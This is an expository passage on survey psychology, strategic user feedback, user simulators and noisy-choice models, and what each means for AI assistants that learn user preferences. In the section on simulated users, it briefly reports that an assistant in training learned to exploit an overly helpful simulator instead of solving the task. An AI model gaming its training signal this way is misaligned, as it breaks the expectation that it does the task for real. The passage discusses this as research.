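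A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Non-attitudes are hard to spot in one person's answers, even when the same two-sided question is asked three times, because a quarter of the people who answer at random will take the same side each time. If 70% of the public answers at random and the rest never switch sides, more than a third of the people who answer consistently have no opinion.

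Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, even from people with firm views. Converse tested this by looking at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the wording was clear enough for people who cared. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, a recent Harvard paper, compares two explanations: non-attitudes and errors in the survey itself. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, the paper found neither sufficient. It also traced a rate of change close to that 23%, 22%, to a 1948 study that asked people a month apart how they would vote.

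Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind at the time. This explains unstable answers without assuming that people have no ideas about the subject. An answer formed this way is the political version of a constructed preference. Similarly, the hiker might say "deep" after thinking of mud and "shallow" after thinking of weight.

*Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) found that a substantial number of people even took positions on public issues that the researchers had invented. By varying the questions between groups, the researchers traced much of this to pressure to answer, which came from how interviewers asked the questions and treated a "don't know". Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) suggest that people may work out what an unfamiliar topic is probably about and give a valid opinion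 on something more general. For example, someone who opposes an invented farm subsidy may dislike subsidies in general. Similarly, the hiker who asked for deep lugs may want boots that grip, in which case an assistant would be more accurate to record "grip" than a tread depth.

An assistant that offers only "yes" and "no" puts the same pressure on users as an interviewer who won't accept "don't know". In a recent American survey experiment, offering "don't know" mattered mainly for people who knew little about politics and for issues that get little attention. Offering only "yes" and "no" is therefore likely to do the most harm when the user is new to the subject.

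### Answers that save effort

The user who tapped the first district could have chosen properly with a minute's thought. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick called this kind of shortcut satisficing, a term from the study of decision-making that means settling for something good enough. To answer a survey question well, people have to search their memory and combine what they find into a judgement. When that takes too much effort, some do it carelessly and others skip it. They may pick the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, endorse the status quo, or give every item much the same rating. They may also say "don't know", so if an assistant adds that option, some users will choose it because they don't know and others because they don't want to think about the question.

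Habitual agreement is especially damaging to an assistant that adds up evidence. Suppose 30% of the tutor's students say yes to everything, regardless of type, and the other 70% answer as the tutor expects. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 for hands-on learners and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 for lecture learners. A student who agrees with everything will do so each time, so the tutor would have to apply the same mixture to a whole series of answers rather than to each answer separately.

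| Answers so far | Tutor's probability of "hands-on" | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Yes, yes | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The student's third "yes" adds almost no evidence about their preferences, because by then it mostly suggests that they agree with everything. A "no" still counts fully, since only attentive students give that answer. A developer could include this mixture of attentive and careless users in the answer model, but would need to know what share of users answer carelessly, and that share probably rises with each extra question.

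### Answers that people withhold or improve

Someone who tells a reading app they want more history may be describing the reader they would like to be. People also withhold opinions that could harm them if shared. Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) reports a poll by the think tank Populace and the survey company YouGov in which 61% of Americans said they keep their true views on sensitive topics to themselves.

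The pollsters measured the gap between public and private views with a list experiment. In the usual design, half the participants see a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of any single statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people must agree with the sensitive one. Comparing this figure with the answers to a direct question shows how much people hold back.

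The method gets accurate results for a group by concealing each member's true answer, so an assistant can't use it to learn what one user wants. The assistant has to ask directly, which works only if the user feels safe enough to answer. A person may be franker with a program than with a pollster because no one is there to disapprove, or less frank because the program keeps a record.

It is easier to measure how much people tell chatbots than to check whether it is true. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) reports that real users wrote an average of 12.8 words per message in conversations where they searched for information. They left much unsaid and relied on the earlier conversation to fill it in. These short messages show that an assistant usually gets an incomplete answer, but not that people are hiding anything.

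### Answers meant to steer the system

Users who know that a system learns from them may also answer inaccurately to influence what it does later. Suppose a meal-planning app shows a user the question "Did you enjoy the lentil soup?" The user did, but expects "yes" to lead to lentils for the next five dinners and "no" to lead to five varied dinners. If they value each lentil dinner at 6 points and each varied one at 8, the honest answer is worth 30 points and the false one 40. They answer "no", and the app infers that they dislike lentils.

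Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, put the difference formally. Let U(z, b) be what a user gets from item z when they respond with behaviour b. A naive user chooses the b that makes U(z, b) as large as possible now. A strategic user maximizes the total over all T rounds,

U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)

knowing that each response affects which items come next. The same person will therefore respond differently to the same song if they believe something different about the algorithm. In that case, an answer model that depends only on the user type and the question leaves out a cause of the answer.

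To test this, the researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions with randomly chosen songs, so nothing they did affected what they heard. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

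Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, skip more songs in the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song, as if they were training the system instead of enjoying the music.

This is strong evidence that feedback depends on what users believe about the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they misreport their tastes. Someone who presses "like" on more of the songs they like is only being more forthcoming. The information about likes should also have mattered most to people who were going to receive recommendations, but the experiment found no clear sign of that. Some participants may have taken the information as a hint about which buttons to use, although this would not explain why the promise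 of recommendations changed behaviour by itself.

The clearest evidence of false answers comes from the participants' own accounts. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't hear too many similar ones, or looked up embarrassing things only in a private browser window. About 47% described behaving strategically on their usual platforms. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the replies, and its results varied widely across ten attempts.

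Some of this behaviour has little to do with the user's own tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people, and a majority believed their actions also affected what other people saw. One avoided liking a sensational news post so as not to spread it, and another liked posts to help their creators.

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) warns that algorithms may misread strategic behaviour and become less accurate, but also describes a model in which such behaviour helps them. In the model, new users exaggerate what is distinctive about their taste, which makes it easier for the system to tell different types of user apart. For example, a jazz lover who also enjoys pop might play only jazz for the first week. This misrepresents the range of music they enjoy but helps the system identify their type. The system can benefit only if it accounts for the exaggeration.

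Honesty is a user's best policy when no other answer would get them a better result. Write V(u, y) for how much a user of type u values what the assistant does after answer y. The condition is

V(u, honest answer) ≥ V(u, y) for every other answer y

Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if people do best by answering truthfully. The selling procedure in the Oregon roulette experiment was incentive compatible because naming a false price could only hurt the student. In Cen and colleagues' model, answering honestly is also best when answers don't affect later recommendations. But users then have little reason to make an effort, and participants who expected no recommendations gave less feedback.

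It would be better for the assistant to respond to an honest answer the way the user would want. The meal planner could ask separately whether the user enjoyed the soup and whether they want it again this week. In conversation, the user can also say things that a row of buttons doesn't allow, such as "I liked it, but not every night." People are probably more likely to add such details if they expect the assistant to take them into account.

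### Simulated users who tell the truth

Developers avoid these problems in training by simulating users who don't have them. In *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an assistant learns to ask clarifying questions before it starts a long research report. Each simulated user has a list of intentions that stays fixed throughout the dialogue, and the simulator bases every reply strictly on that list. The simulated user therefore always knows what they want and never hides it. If a question is too far from anything on the list, or repeats an earlier one, the simulator tells the assistant that the question is irrelevant or redundant.

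Some of these intentions come from the rubrics used to grade the finished reports. The developers picked out requirements that depend on a reader's preferred focus and made them the user's hidden wishes. This gives the assistant something definite to discover, but a "preference" for a section on market structure, for example, may come from the rubric and not from any reader.

A simulator can also be too helpful. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found that language models with only a prompt to play the user often accepted wrong outputs or gave away the correct answer too early. During training, the assistant learned to exploit this instead of solving the task. The researchers also derived a limit on how far an assistant's total reward with real users can differ from its reward in simulation. If δᵢ measures how differently the simulator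 and real people respond at turn i, H is the number of turns, and R is the largest possible reward for one turn, then

gap ≤ R × [ H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_{H−1} ]

An early error has the largest weight because it affects every later turn. If the error is the same size δ at each turn, the bracket equals 15δ for a five-turn conversation and 55δ for a ten-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller.

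### How people differ from simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. The people and the simulators both played the customer and dealt with the same agent.

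Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rate and the users' ratings match those with people. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (the sum of the two rates)

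For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives GPT-4o a score of only about 7 on this measure. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people in how it reacted to problems (87.6, compared with 93.5 for people) but not in communication style (45.1, compared with 87.4).

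| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also disclosed information earlier. A simulated customer often opened with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one might just say they needed help with a return. People got annoyed and demanded to know why the agent couldn't waive a fee, whereas simulators tended to suggest an alternative. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%.

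If a simulated user reveals five facts in answer to one question, an assistant trained with it has little to gain from learning how to ask for the fifth, so it may not learn to. A more careful prompt does not reliably fix the simulator. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings, some of the simulator's features became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

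Zerhoudi and colleagues got a similar result with search conversations. Their prompted simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, nearly three times as many as real users. They tried a terse instruction, repeated revisions and examples of real messages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulator from people. Only further training on real users' messages made the two indistinguishable. The difference mattered for testing, because the prompted simulator found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users had found none.

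### What the simulator does to the assistant

These comparisons don't show whether an unrealistic simulator produces a worse assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of one small language model in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model trained further on messages real people had written to chatbots, and it was more ambiguous and more likely to withhold information.

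The researchers then tried each assistant with both simulators. Other language models scored the conversations, shown here out of 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

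A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would think the two trained assistants were equally good. With a less cooperative simulated user, one did better than the other, and the gap grew as conversations went on.

The advantage of training with a more realistic simulator also appeared with people. In a study of 283 participants, each person worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, comparing replies from two assistants side by side. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

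These gains are moderate, and the assistants were much smaller than current commercial models. But since only the simulator differed, the study is good evidence that training with a cooperative simulated user can lose most of the potential benefit. Using a larger role-playing model as the simulator did not help significantly, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. On a separate benchmark, the more realistic simulator improved creative writing the most and did not significantly improve mathematics or coding, where a correct answer depends less on the user's taste.

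### Goals supplied in advance

The customer-service study gave every participant a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and an instruction sheet listing the conditions. Participants could look up what they "wanted" and had little reason to conceal it, since they had no real secrets to protect and no future recommendations to influence. The gap between 76.0 and 92.7 therefore reflects how much trouble they took and how they expressed themselves. The study doesn't show how users answer when they have no goal yet.

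The writing study came closer to ordinary use because participants chose a topic from a list. But before they used the assistants, they answered preparatory questions, such as who their audience was, so someone who had never considered the audience had to settle on one before an assistant could ask.

Training a simulator on real messages does not remove the assumption that users know what they want from the start. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarize what the user was trying to achieve in each finished conversation, then gave the simulator that summary as its goal from the first message. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to improve a letter, sees two long versions and realizes that they want a short one. The training data would treat that person as having wanted a short letter all along. In some other simulators, the user's preferences develop during the conversation.

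## Are inconsistent answers just random noise?

A traveller who picks a quiet hotel one week and a central one the next may have misread a description. Most preference inference systems treat all such inconsistencies as random errors, usually using the noisy rationality model. That model has an exact formula, so we can work out which inconsistencies it allows and compare them with what people do.

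### The formula for a noisy choice

The formula goes back to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It is usually known as softmax, or Boltzmann rationality, and gives the probability that a person chooses option i from a list:

P(i) = e^(β × vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(β × vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of option i to the person, and the sum runs over every option j on the list. The number β is the person's sensitivity to value. At a sensitivity of zero they choose at random, and as it rises they choose the best option more and more reliably. With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by e^(β × v_A) gives

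P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (v_A − v_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the refrigerator robot used to turn scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability.

| Difference in value | Sensitivity 0 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The 88% figure appears twice because the formula multiplies the difference in value by the sensitivity, so someone who prefers A strongly but chooses carelessly behaves exactly like someone who prefers A mildly and chooses carefully.

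### What the formula rules out

Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B gives the odds between them:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = e^(β × (v_A − v_B))

These odds multiply along a chain. If a person chooses A over B by 2.7 to 1, and B over C by 2.7 to 1, they must choose A over C by about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. They may occasionally choose C by mistake, but they can't usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The odds also don't depend on wording, so two descriptions of the same options must produce the same choices, but they didn't in the disease problem.

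The usual version of the model also treats errors as independent of each other. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. If an assistant knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. With two routes and a 12% chance of error each day, four identical errors in a row would happen only about once in 5,000 times, but people often repeat errors like this because they have habits.

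The softmax formula also restricts how adding a third option can change choices. The odds of choosing A over B depend only on the values of A and B, so adding C must reduce both probabilities in the same proportion. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and sensible people can violate it. Someone who takes the train half the time and the plane half the time won't fly less often because a second, identical train becomes available. With equal values for all three options, the formula predicts that they will fly only a third of the time.

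A more general family, random utility models, can account for the train example. In these models, a person's values vary from one occasion to the next, and the person always picks whichever option is best at that moment. But as *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out, adding an option in these models can never make an existing one more popular. If A is the best of A, B and C on some occasion, it is also the best of A and B. Adding C can therefore reduce how often A is chosen, but never increase it.

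### A worse hotel that changes the choice

In 1982, Joel Huber and colleagues described a pattern that breaks this rule, now known as the attraction effect. Suppose a travel assistant shows a user two hotels and then adds a third:

| Hotel | Price per night | Walk to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Central | $150 | 5 minutes |
| Cheap | $100 | 20 minutes |
| Decoy | $170 | 8 minutes |

The decoy is worse than the central hotel in both respects, but it is closer to the centre than the cheap one. Suppose travellers split evenly between the original two hotels, and the decoy's value is 2 lower than theirs at a sensitivity of 1. The softmax formula then predicts that 47% will choose each of the original hotels and 6% the decoy. In the attraction effect, adding the decoy increases the share choosing the central hotel. If that share rose to 60%, with 38% choosing the cheap hotel and 2% the decoy,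 an assistant using softmax would infer that these travellers now care more about location, because it would have no way to attribute the change to its own list.

One explanation is that people compare options by rank. In a model from *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), the decoy changes how the original options rank. With only two hotels, the central one ranks first on location and second on price, and the cheap one ranks first on price and second on location. Adding the decoy pushes the cheap hotel down to third on location and leaves the other ranks unchanged. The traveller can therefore switch to the central hotel while caring about the same two attributes throughout.

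*Associative Networks in Decision Making* also covers a "phantom" version, in which people can see the decoy but can't choose it. For example, a hotel marked "sold out" could affect which available hotel a user picks. No amount of random variation in the user's values can explain either effect, because both require the context to influence the choice.

### The same choices from opposite values

If the standard formula is wrong, a developer can't learn a better one from people's behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, R, which represents what the person values, and a planner, p, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p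 and R from it.

For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner connects the two. Consider a traveller who always picks the central hotel:

| Value of a central location | How the traveller chooses | Hotel chosen |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Picks the option with the highest value | Central |
| −1 | Picks the option with the lowest value | Central |
| 0 | Picks the central hotel whatever its value | Central |

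The softmax formula has the same ambiguity if a developer allows the sensitivity β to be negative. Reversing the signs of β and every value v leaves each product β × v unchanged, so the probabilities don't change either.

Watching the traveller for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the three explanations still predict identical behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem either. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. A realistic account of human biases needs a long program, usually longer than one for an account in which people want exactly what they do, or want nothing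 at all. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is short.

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People constantly make them about one another and often agree. Hardly anyone would believe that the traveller hates central hotels and keeps booking them by mistake. It is less obvious whether the Oregon students' mistake was in their choices or in their prices, or whether the commuter on the longer route has a bad habit or likes walking past a bakery. An assistant can ask, but the reply is another piece of behaviour, and using it requires an assumption about when people describe their motives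 correctly.

### What a wrong error model costs

Researchers can't easily measure how much a wrong model of people's errors matters, because they would need to know what the people really wanted. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people instead. Each simulated person had known values and one bias, such as optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, or myopia (giving too little weight to the future). The researchers then used a program to estimate each simulated person's values from their actions.

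When the program had a correct model of people's bias, it could often infer the values of irrational people more easily than those of rational ones. In small random environments, all but one of the biases tested improved inference at one or more strengths. The exception was a bias based on how people perceive gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of values, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they valued, so their behaviour provided almost no information about their values. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour provided about one bit of information, half of the two bits needed to tell the four sets apart.

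Random errors can help for a similar reason. Someone who never made a mistake would always choose A over B, whether they preferred it slightly or strongly. A noisy chooser with a sensitivity of 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference in value is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2, so how often they pick B indicates how strongly they prefer A.

But these benefits depend on the program having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had it treat biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one environment, a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The program infers that the two rewards are worth about the same to them, and more evidence of this kind would make it more confident in that wrong answer.

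The program's model of the bias didn't have to be perfect. When the program was given the type of bias but not its strength, it often did better than when it assumed noisy rationality. The same was true when it assumed a slightly different kind of myopia. This is encouraging for developers, who might know that people respond to anchors without knowing how strongly a particular user does. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and it came from the same family of mathematical models that the program used. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody has a complete list of them.

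Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour can lead to badly wrong inferences about their values. When actions can vary continuously, the model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour while the squared error in the inferred values is more than half its maximum.

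For example, suppose that a budget slider can stop anywhere between 0 and 100, and that one user stopped it at exactly 43.2. Suppose also that people with one particular taste stop very close to 43.2 far more often than the model predicts, but otherwise behave as expected. The interval is so narrow that the model is almost perfect overall, but it gives the wrong interpretation of the only stop in the data. This is unlikely, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data.

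Under more ordinary conditions, Hong and colleagues proved a reassuring result:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average gap between real and predicted behaviour

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and halving it halves the limit on the error. The main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the person's possible values, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. If people behave almost the same way whatever they value, c is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful.

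The researchers tested this with ten people playing a game where the goal was to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed expert play could easily mistake the crash site for the target. As the researchers shifted their model's assumptions from expert play towards how these people played, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

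The landing pad had a definite position, and the proof likewise assumes that the person has one true set of values that enough data would identify. A user whose preference depends on the wording of the question doesn't fit this assumption. A better model would predict their answers more accurately, but the theorem doesn't determine which of their preferences the model should recover.

### Language models as predictors of people

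Many systems now have a language model predict how a user would answer instead of using an explicit formula. These predictions rest on their own assumptions about human error. To test those assumptions, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked language models what people would choose in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles. They compared the predictions with the real choices and with expected value.

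| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o's predictions correlate better with people's choices, but it also made the model predict that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

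People also expect others to be more rational than they really are. In a separate task, GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from what they chose, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that people drew from the same choices. A developer who checks a simulated user by reading its conversations may therefore find it believable, because the developer shares that expectation.

The models in that study are now several generations old. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models repeated experiments on business decisions and, on average, came closer to the best decision than people had. One experiment measured how strongly forecasters react to the latest change in demand. When demand was stable, the ideal reaction was 0 and people's was 0.59. When it was unstable, the ideal was 0.94 and people's was 0.89. All the models reacted less than people did in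 both conditions, which brought them closer to the ideal when demand was stable but further from it when demand was unstable. "Too rational" therefore doesn't fully describe how the models differ from people.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The more reasoning a player expects from the others, the lower they should guess. HSE University, where several of the researchers work, reports that the models chose significantly higher numbers against first-year undergraduates. The models adjusted somewhat for their opponents' sophistication but still overestimated it.

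Other studies have examined the choices language models make for themselves, which matter when a model plays the user. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models were more human-like in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely had circular preferences but often violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They did worse on this than on any of the other five tests of rationality.

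Language models can also respond to context for different reasons from people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. A sentence describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, rather than as routine, more than doubled the average model's rate of choosing the premium version. People shift in the same direction. According to a recent economic theory, they do so because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the model and context combinations showed both changes. A simulated user could therefore reproduce a known context effect and still react wrongly when the price changes. The study did not run the same test on people, so the comparison relies on the theory being right about them.

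### The same reply, scored twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether inconsistency in AI training data is random. The researchers used two public collections of ratings. In PRISM, people scored replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers found pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

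They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall. The 20% is the safer figure, because the 56% seems to come from a much broader count of about 44,000 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. If that count includes different replies to the same prompt, many of the differences may be reasonable, since one reply can be better than another.

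For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI system were all identical. This left 44, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these into four categories by reading the content:

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
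| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater seems to have misread or misunderstood | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

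A rater could reasonably find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. The three scores for a greeting have no similar explanation, but they might depend on what the rater had just read, since a plain greeting looks better after a rude reply than after a charming one.

These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so a strong link between content and category was almost inevitable. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the non-attitude category, and they take this as evidence that their categories capture something real. The 44 cases are good evidence that people give very different scores to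 identical replies, but weaker evidence about why.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but it has three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 17% of the 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Requests | Average harm score, version A | Average harm score, version B | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
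|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. The average for this pair also fell by 15 points, which suggests that the wording shifted people's scores in a common direction. Version A was about ignoring alarms, while version B was about maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdowns. Some raters may have thought these described different things, but a safety filter would presumably need to treat them alike.

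For the app requests, more than a fifth of raters changed their score a lot between the two wordings, yet the averages were almost the same. Each wording may have alarmed different people, or the raters may have been erratic and would have changed their scores even if they had seen the same wording twice. We can't tell which without exact repeats, so this pair fits the random-noise view quite well.

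In four other pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. In 8% of these comparisons, the rater scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a much more graphic version. A follow-up survey also found some effects of wording, but it had only 15 participants.

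### Did the errors lean in one direction?

Random errors should cancel out when a developer averages many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these don't, because less consistent raters were also more lenient. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance for random sets of requests scored by the same rater

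A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored requests in the theme more alike than requests in general. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65.

The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, though the paper's summary describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. If both halves gave about the same number of ratings, the overall average lies midway between theirs, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

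The ratio may also reflect differences in severity between the requests in a theme, as well as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five requests that range from mild to extreme. A strict rater who scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100 has a low variance. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a high variance, even if that rater would give the same scores next week. Because the scale stops at 100, scores can't vary much when a rater finds nearly everything in a theme harmful. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the scale's upper limit.

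Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated five-rater panels, like those a developer might use, that decided by majority whether a request scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix gives 17 reversals for panels of only the more consistent raters and 11 for panels of the less consistent ones, but doesn't show how these lead to 18.6%. The result shows that the choice of raters matters in small panels, but not that the filtered judgements are better. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

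### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Defenders of the usual approach can accept all this and reply that more flexible statistical models already exist. These can give each rater their own sensitivity and each item its own difficulty. Laidlaw and Dragan's model goes further and assumes that people choose a whole pattern of behaviour, with better patterns more likely. After seeing the commuter take the longer route several times, it predicts that they will do so again. In a cooking game, it predicted people's actions far better than the standard model, and about as well as a system trained on much more human data.

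Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the four categories need different treatment. A non-attitude should carry no weight in training, a constructed preference carries some information, and a measurement artefact should be fixed with a better questionnaire. But a noise model can represent some of these differences. A developer could assume that some answers come from people with a sensitivity of zero, so those answers would hardly affect the result. The mathematics allows this, but the developer would need data from repeated questions to estimate how many such answers there are.

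A richer model can't decide which answer to count as the preference. Suppose a developer adds a term for wording to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the logarithm of the odds is v + w, where v is the preference and w is the push from the wording. In the original disease problem, 72% of students chose the sure programme when the question was about lives saved, and 22% did when it was about deaths. Treating the two groups as one average person, these shares give logarithms of 0.94 and −1.27. The difference of 2.21 between the wordings is clear, but v could be almost anything:

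| Assumption about the wording | Share who "really" prefer the sure programme |
|---|---|
| "Saved" is neutral | 72% |
| "Die" is neutral | 22% |
| Both push equally hard in opposite directions | 46% |

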